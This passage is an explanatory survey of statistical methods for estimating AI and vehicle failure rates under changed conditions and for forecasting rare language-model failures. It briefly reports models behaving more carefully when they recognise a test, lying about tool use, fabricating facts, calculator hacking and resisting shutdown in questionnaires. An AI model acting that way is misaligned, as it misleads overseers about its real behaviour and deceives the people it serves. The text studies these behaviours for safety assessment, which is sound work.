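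The table shows why that is a mistake. After 1,000 clean trials in A, the first two rows add up to 95%, so the assessor is 95% sure that A meets the target. But the second row, the only one in which B is worse than A, has grown from 10% to 13%, so the assessor is now only 87% sure that B is no worse. The guaranteed confidence in B is therefore 82%, not 85%.

A longer clean record makes the problem worse, because it may show only that A was easy. If the car's failure probability in A is one in 10,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 trials in a row, compared with 100% if A is so easy that the car never fails there. A clean record is therefore evidence that A is easy, and under this prior, an easy A comes with an unacceptable B. With no trials in B, guaranteed confidence peaks at about 83% after 2,200 clean trials in A, then falls to 72% after 10,000 and 5% after 50,000.

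Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which a perfect A implies a slightly inadequate B. They object to it too, but point out that the three stated beliefs do not exclude it. They advise going back to the evidence to see whether it supports a stronger belief.

One such belief is that B has the same 90% chance of being no worse than A whatever the value of *X*_A. A clean record in A then leaves φ unchanged. Confidence in B is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and can rise to 90% as the record grows. It need not go higher, because the remaining 10% is the chance that B is worse than A, which trials in A do not test.

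Salako and colleagues describe cases that could justify this belief. B might be the same system as A with an independent safety monitor added, so that it fails only where A would have failed. Or A might be a stress test, with more of the difficult cases than real use.

The coding agent's tests would be a stress test of this kind for customers who send 90% five-minute tasks and 10% half-hour tasks. These customers would see a failure rate of 0.75%, compared with 1% in the tests. Whatever the exact figures, their rate would be lower as long as half-hour tasks fail more often than five-minute tasks and each kind fails as often as it did in the tests. The developer can't make this argument for five-hour jobs with live tools, which are probably harder than anything in the tests.

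### Failures with missing or wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the operating record is accurate and detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a log counts failures but does not record their type. Its example is a monitor that can intervene in a driverless car's decisions. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger.

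The missing detail makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it matters a great deal after one failure. In one example, an assessor who takes the two types into account then needs about 1,000 times as many further decisions without a failure to get back to 95% confidence as one who ignores the types.

Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of clean decisions is enough. For example, suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger. Under the worst prior, a good monitor never does, so a single missed danger proves that the monitor is not good.

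An assessor who has only the total number of failures can get a cautious answer by calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and reporting the lowest, as Salako and Muhammad recommend.

Salako and Muhammad leave wrong labels to future work, but a single one could sharply lower the developer's confidence in the coding agent. The developer had 1,731 clean trials and 95% confidence. Suppose the developer also believes that every such agent wipes a directory in at least one in a million tasks. If one of the 1,731 trials was actually a wipe logged as clean, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 2%, and getting back to 95% would take about 8,500 trials in total, with no further failures.

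The fall is so steep because, under the worst prior, a good agent now fails only once in a million tasks, so even one failure is strong evidence of a bad agent. A flat prior would give about 52%. The 2% figure is therefore extreme, but 95% would be too high under either prior. An assessor who relies on a clean record should recheck a sample of the tasks recorded as successes.

### Who decides that the new conditions are no worse?

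The result depends heavily on φ, which people have little experience estimating. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case where anyone had quantified this belief. They suggest estimating it from how often similar changes have made systems less reliable, or from how the new system's design differs from the old one's.

In the winter example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues motivate a φ of 90% with the evidence that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They give no formula for deriving φ from these percentages.

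The comparison also accounts only for how often difficult scenarios occur. Suppose the car fails in one in 1,000 difficult scenarios and one in 10,000 ordinary ones. Summer is then safer overall, but it would be more dangerous than winter if its failure rate in ordinary scenarios were about 50% higher, perhaps because more cyclists are on the road.

A developer could instead estimate φ from its own history. If two of its last 20 expansions into new conditions had raised the failure rate, the obvious estimate of φ would be 90%. But the 95% interval for two out of 20 is about 1% to 32%, so φ could be from 68% to 99%. With 95% confidence in A, the guaranteed confidence in B would be from 63% to 94%. The estimate also assumes that the next expansion resembles the earlier 20.

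The Challenger launch is an example of a new condition that was worse. Suppose everyone on the teleconference had been 95% sure that the risk in mild weather was acceptable, because every earlier shuttle had returned. An engineer who put φ, the probability that 31°F was no worse, at only 10% would have at least 0.95 + 0.10 − 1, or 5%, confidence that the risk at 31°F was acceptable. A manager who thought temperature made no difference, and put φ at 90%, would have at least 85% confidence based on the same flights.

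The manager could not have learned from the calculation that 90% was wrong. The evidence against it was Thiokol's bench test with cold rubber and the soot from the January 1985 flight, and the manager would have had to consider both when choosing φ.

When B is probably worse, the assessor can instead state how much worse it might be. If the coding agent's developer is 95% sure that *X*_A is at most one in 1,000, and 90% sure that *X*_B is at most ten times *X*_A, they can be at least 85% sure that *X*_B is at most one in 100. But someone still has to justify the factor of ten. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's O-ring estimates imply that the risk of catastrophe was about 6.5 times higher at 31°F than at 60°F. That factor came from extrapolating a fitted curve, so using it would bring back the original problem of estimating risk in untested conditions.

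A few direct trials in B can lower the estimated failure probability more than a long argument over φ. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses in A, and 90% sure that it does no worse in B. The average failure probability in B could still be as high as 11%, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails there. Ten trials in B without a failure reduce that figure to 0.5%.

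### What language models would need

Most worked examples of this method are about vehicles, and one is about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Their numbers are illustrative, and none involves carrying a language model's safety record over from one set of conditions to another.

The closest work on language models is *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It uses a set of priors instead of a single one, and weights benchmark results by how often users send each kind of task. Results on Python tasks can inform the estimate for C++ tasks, because both are coding, but not the estimate for legal tasks, which the paper treats as independent of coding.

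Their method requires each task to start in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. They say that long conversations and agent workflows, where one result affects the next, need a fundamentally different approach. An assessor could treat a whole five-hour job as one trial, but jobs that share files or memory would still affect one another.

Salako and Muhammad show that if there is even some doubt about whether trials are independent, guaranteed confidence can rise at first but eventually fall toward zero as failure-free trials accumulate. It falls because a long run of successes could simply mean that the system has been in an easy stretch.

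A developer would also need grounds for the starting beliefs. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing them on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately. For the coding agent, this would be a block on deleting files, but many language model failures, such as giving bad medical advice, have no such barrier. For φ, the developer would need failure rates from before and after many earlier changes in use, measured the same way each time.

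Evaluation awareness can also make deployment worse than testing, even if the tasks are identical, because a model may behave more carefully when it recognizes a test. In that case, a developer who assumed a φ of 90% would be making the manager's mistake, and passing more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

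## Forecasting rare language model failures from small samples

Even if customers send exactly the kinds of query that a developer tested, they send far more of them. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts the failure probability at no more than 0.3%. That allows up to 3,000 failures in a million queries, but the true number could be zero. To get an estimate instead of a bound, Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to cause a failure and extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities.

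### Elicitation probability

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows a given unwanted behavior. The average of this probability over the deployment distribution is the failure probability.

A single pass or fail reveals little about this number. Suppose the coding agent would wipe a directory in one of every 50 runs of one task, and in one of every billion runs of another. If the developer runs each task once, the agent will probably pass both. Only repeated runs, or a direct calculation from the model's word probabilities, would show that the first task is far more dangerous.

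How the risk is spread across queries also matters. A failure probability of 0.1% could mean that every query fails once in 1,000 attempts, or that one query in 1,000 fails every time. In the first case, anyone who keeps retrying a query will eventually get a failure. In the second, the developer might remove most of the risk by finding and blocking a few queries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests often have a low but nonzero probability of eliciting a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without wording designed to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they first generated one answer by always taking the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at an ordinary level of randomness.

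| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. But it found one for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If the five models' safe answers are about equally easy to misjudge, the judge cannot wrongly flag much more than one safe answer in 50,000, which is too few to explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

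### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(100,000) is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment of 100,000 queries. An evaluation of 1,000 queries is too small to measure *Q*(100,000) directly, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation.

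They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*), or equivalently *p* = exp(−e^−ψ)

The score rises with *p* and can take any value, positive or negative, so a straight line through the scores never implies a probability below 0 or above 1. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

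log *S*(ψ) = *a* · ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest score is roughly the score that one query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the score that one in 1,000 reaches.

The score that one query in *n* exceeds is the one at which *S* equals 1/*n*. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, the line gives:

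−log *n* = *a* · ψ + *b*, so ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The final equation in Jones and colleagues' paper has log *n* − *b* instead, which does not follow from the previous step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which analyzes the same method, has the correct sign.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 5%. Their scores are −1.527 and −1.097. The line through these two points has *a* = −5.355 and *b* = −12.78. For one query in 100,000, log *n* is 11.51, so:

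ψ = −(11.51 − 12.78) / (−5.355) ≈ −0.237

*p* = exp(−e^0.237) ≈ 28%

With the sign as printed, the formula would give an answer of 99%. It would also give 96% for the 1-in-100 query, where the line was drawn to give 1%, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. One is how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In this example, a query that fails more than half the time should turn up about once in 2.5 million. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

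1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Why the tail might be straight

The method takes its justification from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function is:

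*S*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/β))

When *x* is large, the inner exponential ε is small, so 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Then log *S*(*x*) is approximately −*x*/β + μ/β, which is linear in *x*.

The theory does not show that elicitation scores must follow the Gumbel form, so Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with training. In training, the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall steadily as developers use more computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like more training, so they expect the worst score to rise steadily with log *n*. They present this as intuition and test it empirically.

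Even with a Gumbel limit, the logarithm of the survival function may not be a straight line over the range a forecast has to cover. The maximum of a large sample from a normal distribution approaches the Gumbel form, for example, but the logarithm of the normal survival function keeps bending downward. A line fitted at one query in 1,000 would therefore forecast too high a score for one query in a billion. If the true tail bends upward instead, the forecast will be too low.

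### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each topic and calculated how likely each query was to produce one particular harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest probability of that sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

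They compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores rather than a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
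| How often queries exceed a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer with a single evaluation set would not know whether its forecast was among the 72% or the 28%.

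The straight line's average error for the worst query fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 evaluation queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. The log-normal baseline hardly improved, probably because most of the extra queries had ordinary scores.

The straight line also underestimated the worst query less often (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal), and underestimates are the more dangerous error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* offers a likely reason why the line tends to overestimate. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but that score's rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,800. This makes scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, so the extended line tends to be too high.

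The harmful sentence stood in for harmful answers in general, since a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. This test left less room for large errors than the main one, because its deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling.

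Another test covered misaligned choices, such as resisting a shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The forecasts for the worst prompt had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts. On questions where no evaluation prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. A model that picks a misaligned option on a questionnaire may not act that way when it has real tools.

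Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries, a better one or one that could make more attempts on the same budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100. The forecasts could therefore help identify large differences in risk but were not much use for small ones.

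### Chance and missing kinds of query

Even if the fitted line were exactly right, the worst query's elicitation probability would be uncertain, because the worst of 100,000 random queries varies from one sample to the next. In the worked example, the forecast is 28%, but the actual value would fall between 21% and 48% in 90% of deployments of that size. This range excludes any error from fitting the line to only ten points.

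*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* divides the forecast error into this noise, curvature in the tail, and kinds of query that the evaluation missed. Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but adds queries that are more ordinary, which may lie on a different part of a curved tail.

Kinds of query missing from the evaluation are harder to deal with. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, so the forecast from its ten highest scores would probably still be 28% for the worst of 100,000 queries. The deployment would contain about ten queries with the phrase, and the worst query's elicitation probability would be 100%. The developer could not detect this problem from the ten scores, even though both sets of queries came from the same source.

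### Importance sampling

Measuring low elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, then 500 answers have only about a 5% chance of including a failure, so the estimate would usually be zero.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the unwanted behavior more often. It then gives each answer a weight to correct for the switch. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *R*(*x*) is the proposal's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is:

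(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *R*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose the proposal gives harmful answers half the time, so 500 samples contain about 250 of them. Those answers are on average 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model, so their average weight is 1/5,000. The estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

The weights work like the ones that adjusted the coding agent's test results for a different mix of tasks, so they also require overlap. If the proposal almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low. A good proposal must therefore fail often but otherwise stay close to the original model.

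Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model as its proposal. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, where it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

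The brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per query, too few to reliably confirm very low probabilities. If the true probability of a harmful answer were one in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left queries with no harmful answers out of the comparison. For one query to Phi-4, importance sampling gave an elicitation probability of five in a trillion. That estimate may be right, but checking it by brute-force sampling would be impractical.

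The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator with only ordinary access cannot use it. Its results depend on the judge. Angell and colleagues tested the method on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering, and left conversations and agents to future work. For a coding agent, the calculation would have to cover every step of a long job.

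*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how likely rare outputs are from studying what they look like. Importance sampling can help with both, because it also produces harmful answers that the developer can read.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The model always outputs its top choice, so all the randomness comes from the input.

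Methods that search for inputs triggering a rare event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. An alternative by Wu and Hilton splits the model's internal activity on real inputs into two parts and recombines them in new pairs, which turns *n* recorded examples into *n*² artificial ones. But it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

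Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. If each step has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, all six steps in a series have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The method moves through artificial states of internal activity that get closer to the event, estimates the chance of each step, and multiplies those chances. It relies on a fitted description of the model's normal internal activity, so it too can be biased if that description is wrong.

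Which method did better depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. One standard penalty for an estimate *p* of a true probability *q* is *q*/*p* − log(*q*/*p*) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Under penalties like this, Wu and Hilton's overestimates could score better than Parulekar and Liu's estimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but one deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not.

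### Rewording the query

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around safeguards. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording.

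Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it also favors estimates that are too high by mistake. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the result directly by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

An evaluation that includes each request in only one wording can make a model look much safer than it will be when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. Repeated sampling doesn't fix this, because it covers only the wordings in the test.

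### What counts as a failure

Before forecasting failures, the developer has to decide what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* shows how much this choice can affect the forecast. The study multiplies a model's failure probability by the number of queries to get an expected number of incidents, and repeats the calculation for three definitions of failure. Each model answered the same 90 risky prompts 100 times.

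| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, incidents per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS-20B, incidents per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

The ratio changes so much because the models fail in different ways. Gemma failed to refuse clearly in 14% of its answers but almost never produced gibberish. GPT-OSS nearly always refused clearly when it should have, but 6% of its answers were gibberish. A bank worried about harmful advice and a company worried about broken answers could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

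The study also reports that the two models looked almost equally safe in a benchmark-style test with three answers per prompt, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. It attributes the contrast to the small number of answers, but more answers make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the study's scoring rules, the results from 100 answers per prompt would give scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why these scores are so much lower, so the answers were probably collected or graded differently in the two tests.

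The incident counts also apply only to queries like the 90 risky prompts. If one customer query in 1,000 resembles them and the rest never cause a failure, Gemma would give about five harmful answers per 100,000 queries instead of 5,361.

### Another choice of curve

The formula *p* = exp(−e^−ψ), which turns a score back into a probability, is a link function, like those that gave very different answers for O-rings at 31°F. It is the complementary log-log link with passes and failures swapped. Jones and colleagues could instead have drawn a straight line against log *n* on a probit or logit scale. The table shows the result of each choice for the worked example.

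| Rarity of the query | Jones and colleagues' score | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 17% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 39% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 44% | 66% | 88% |

All three curves agree on the evaluation data, but their forecasts for one query in 100,000 range from 28% to 59%. Real data would include ten scores instead of two points, but those scores would be noisy and cover only a factor of ten in rarity, so they would seldom be enough to distinguish the curves.

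A developer can check the choice of curve by fitting each candidate to 1,000 queries, running 10,000 more and seeing which curve came closest to the new results. Jones and colleagues' tests work this way, and they give some reason to trust the line up to about 100,000 queries. The researchers suggest that extending it to billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, and their tests covered at most three.

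Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, by randomly splitting each set of machine-written queries. They say they did not study distribution shift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* has since tested the forecasts on real user traffic.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for unseen queries by randomly assigning 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and the rest to deployment. The forecast was accurate, but the test was easy because nearly every "unseen" query was a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request were assigned to deployment was about 0.01%.

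## Experiments that predict failure rates under changed conditions

To test a forecast for changed conditions, researchers need failure rates from both the old and new conditions. Image classification offers many such pairs, because researchers have trained thousands of models to label photographs and keep collecting new photographs to test them on.

### Accuracy on a line

Older theory only loosely limited how much a model's accuracy could change on new data. If the distance between the old and new data was 0.3 on a suitable scale, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data could have anything from 65% to 100% on the new. Miller, Taori and colleagues found a much tighter pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained models on one set of images, then tested each model on unseen images of the same kind and on images from another source. When they plotted the two accuracies against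 each other, the points often fell almost exactly on a line.

The line is straight on a probit scale, which uses the same curve Φ as the probit link:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports *a* = 0.842 and *b* = −0.216 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to build a matching test set. With these values, a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1, so its failure rate should rise from 5% to about 12%. A model with 99% accuracy should get 95.9%, so its failure rate should rise from 1% to about 4%. The better model is still better on the new photographs, but its failure rate grows by a larger factor.

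The fit was almost as close for satellite images taken several years after the training images. It was poor for images of tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that detected tumors with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Lohn had argued a year earlier that image classifiers lose accuracy only gradually as inputs move away from the training data. At the new hospital, some did but others failed completely, and their original test scores did not predict which models would fail.

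Miller and colleagues partly explain the line with a simplified mathematical model, in which it appears when the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned and leaves the pattern of variation in the data unchanged except in scale. They checked the second condition by adding random noise to photographs. The line explained 44% of the variation between classifiers when the noise was ordinary, and 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. The first condition fails if an adversary chooses the new inputs after studying the classifiers, so the line is a poor basis for forecasting deliberate misuse.

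### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer needs correct labels for some of the new data to find *a* and *b*, but anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for new labels by measuring how often two models gave the same answer. They plotted agreement on the new data against agreement on the old. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

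For the model that scored 95% on CIFAR-10, the agreement line would predict 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, close to the 87.9% from the accuracy line. Across the datasets where the pattern held, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. On the tissue samples, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, and a developer could have taken the missing agreement line as a warning without labeling anything. Baek and colleagues could not fully explain why the lines match, and they match only for neural networks.

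Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, including agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. A method counted as effective if it ranked the models in roughly the right order of accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.7.

| New data | Effective methods, out of ten | Rank correlation for agreement |
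|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 9 | 0.99 |
| A rebuilt test set for ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 5 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife photographs from cameras in new places | 0 | 0.51 |
| Blond men, after training in which most blond people were women | 0 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 1 | −0.53 |

The methods worked best on artificial damage, the kind of change most earlier studies had used to test them. They did worst where the models had learned a misleading shortcut. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be confident that a blond man is not blond, and other models with the same training will agree. Even with a perfect rank correlation, the methods would identify the best model but not its failure rate.

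### Averages that hide a reversal

The line can also hide failures within the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on the old data were less accurate. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in a group containing 77% of the images.

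Both figures can be true because a large gain on 23% of the images can outweigh a small loss on the other 77%. Suppose one model beats another on the old data. On the new data, it does 2 percentage points worse than the other model on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher, although most patients would be better off with the other model.

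The researchers searched for these groups, so finding some negative correlations is unsurprising. But the pattern also held on models they hadn't used to choose the images, and random groups of images kept the positive correlation. The reversed group ranged from 6% of a set of drawings to about half of a set of online comments.

A 2026 conference paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, goes further and attributes the line to researchers' choice of benchmarks. It identifies when a shift will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and finds that most leading datasets do not include such shifts. If so, the line may have looked common because researchers seldom collected data where it would not hold. A developer who has seen the line hold for several past changes has evidence about similar changes, but not about a change that makes a shortcut misleading.

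### Uncertainty as a signal in language models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimate a language model's accuracy from its uncertainty as it writes. They measure that uncertainty with entropy, which is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next word are at each step. They summarize the entropy across each answer and train a small classifier on the summaries of answers already marked right or wrong. To estimate accuracy on a new set of questions, they average the classifier's predictions over that set.

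They tested it on nine models and ten math and science benchmarks. When they trained the classifier on one easy and one very hard benchmark, its average error on the others was 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. When they trained it on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the average error was 9 to 19 points. We would expect this if difficulty is the main covariate, because the first pair covers the whole range of difficulty, while the second requires extrapolating to easier and harder benchmarks.

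The method was less dependable on real conversations, where its estimates tracked the scores of an automated judge for only four of the nine models. A developer would need labeled conversations to find out whether the method works for its own model. An error of 3 percentage points is also far too large for estimating the rate of misbehavior that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies.

### Simulating a deployment

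A developer replacing a chatbot already has a record of what people asked the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and language models with fixed instructions, called graders, label each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for how often that misbehavior will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same graders label its real replies to check the forecast.

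The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed it. They left out business customers, file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

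The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team improved its simulation after the release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

### Better on direction than on size

OpenAI's existing tests include adversarial prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Simulation and these prompts could both forecast the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those cases (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%).

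In five of the 13 cases, simulation was right and the adversarial prompts were wrong. The reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, simulation would be the right one all five times by chance about one time in 32. Three of the five cases involved extremist content, where the adversarial prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Counting changes of every size, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16. This comparison is closer to a developer's position before release, when nobody knows which rates will change most.

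Williams and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that comes from some kinds of misbehavior always being far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for predictions from simulation and 0.87 for predictions that repeat GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was a factor of roughly 1.5 for both methods.

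| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was not significantly more accurate overall than the previous model's rates (*p* = 0.66). It did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but the scoring rule penalized its largest misses heavily. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it hurt the score more than the forecast for calculator hacking did because fabricated facts were much more common.

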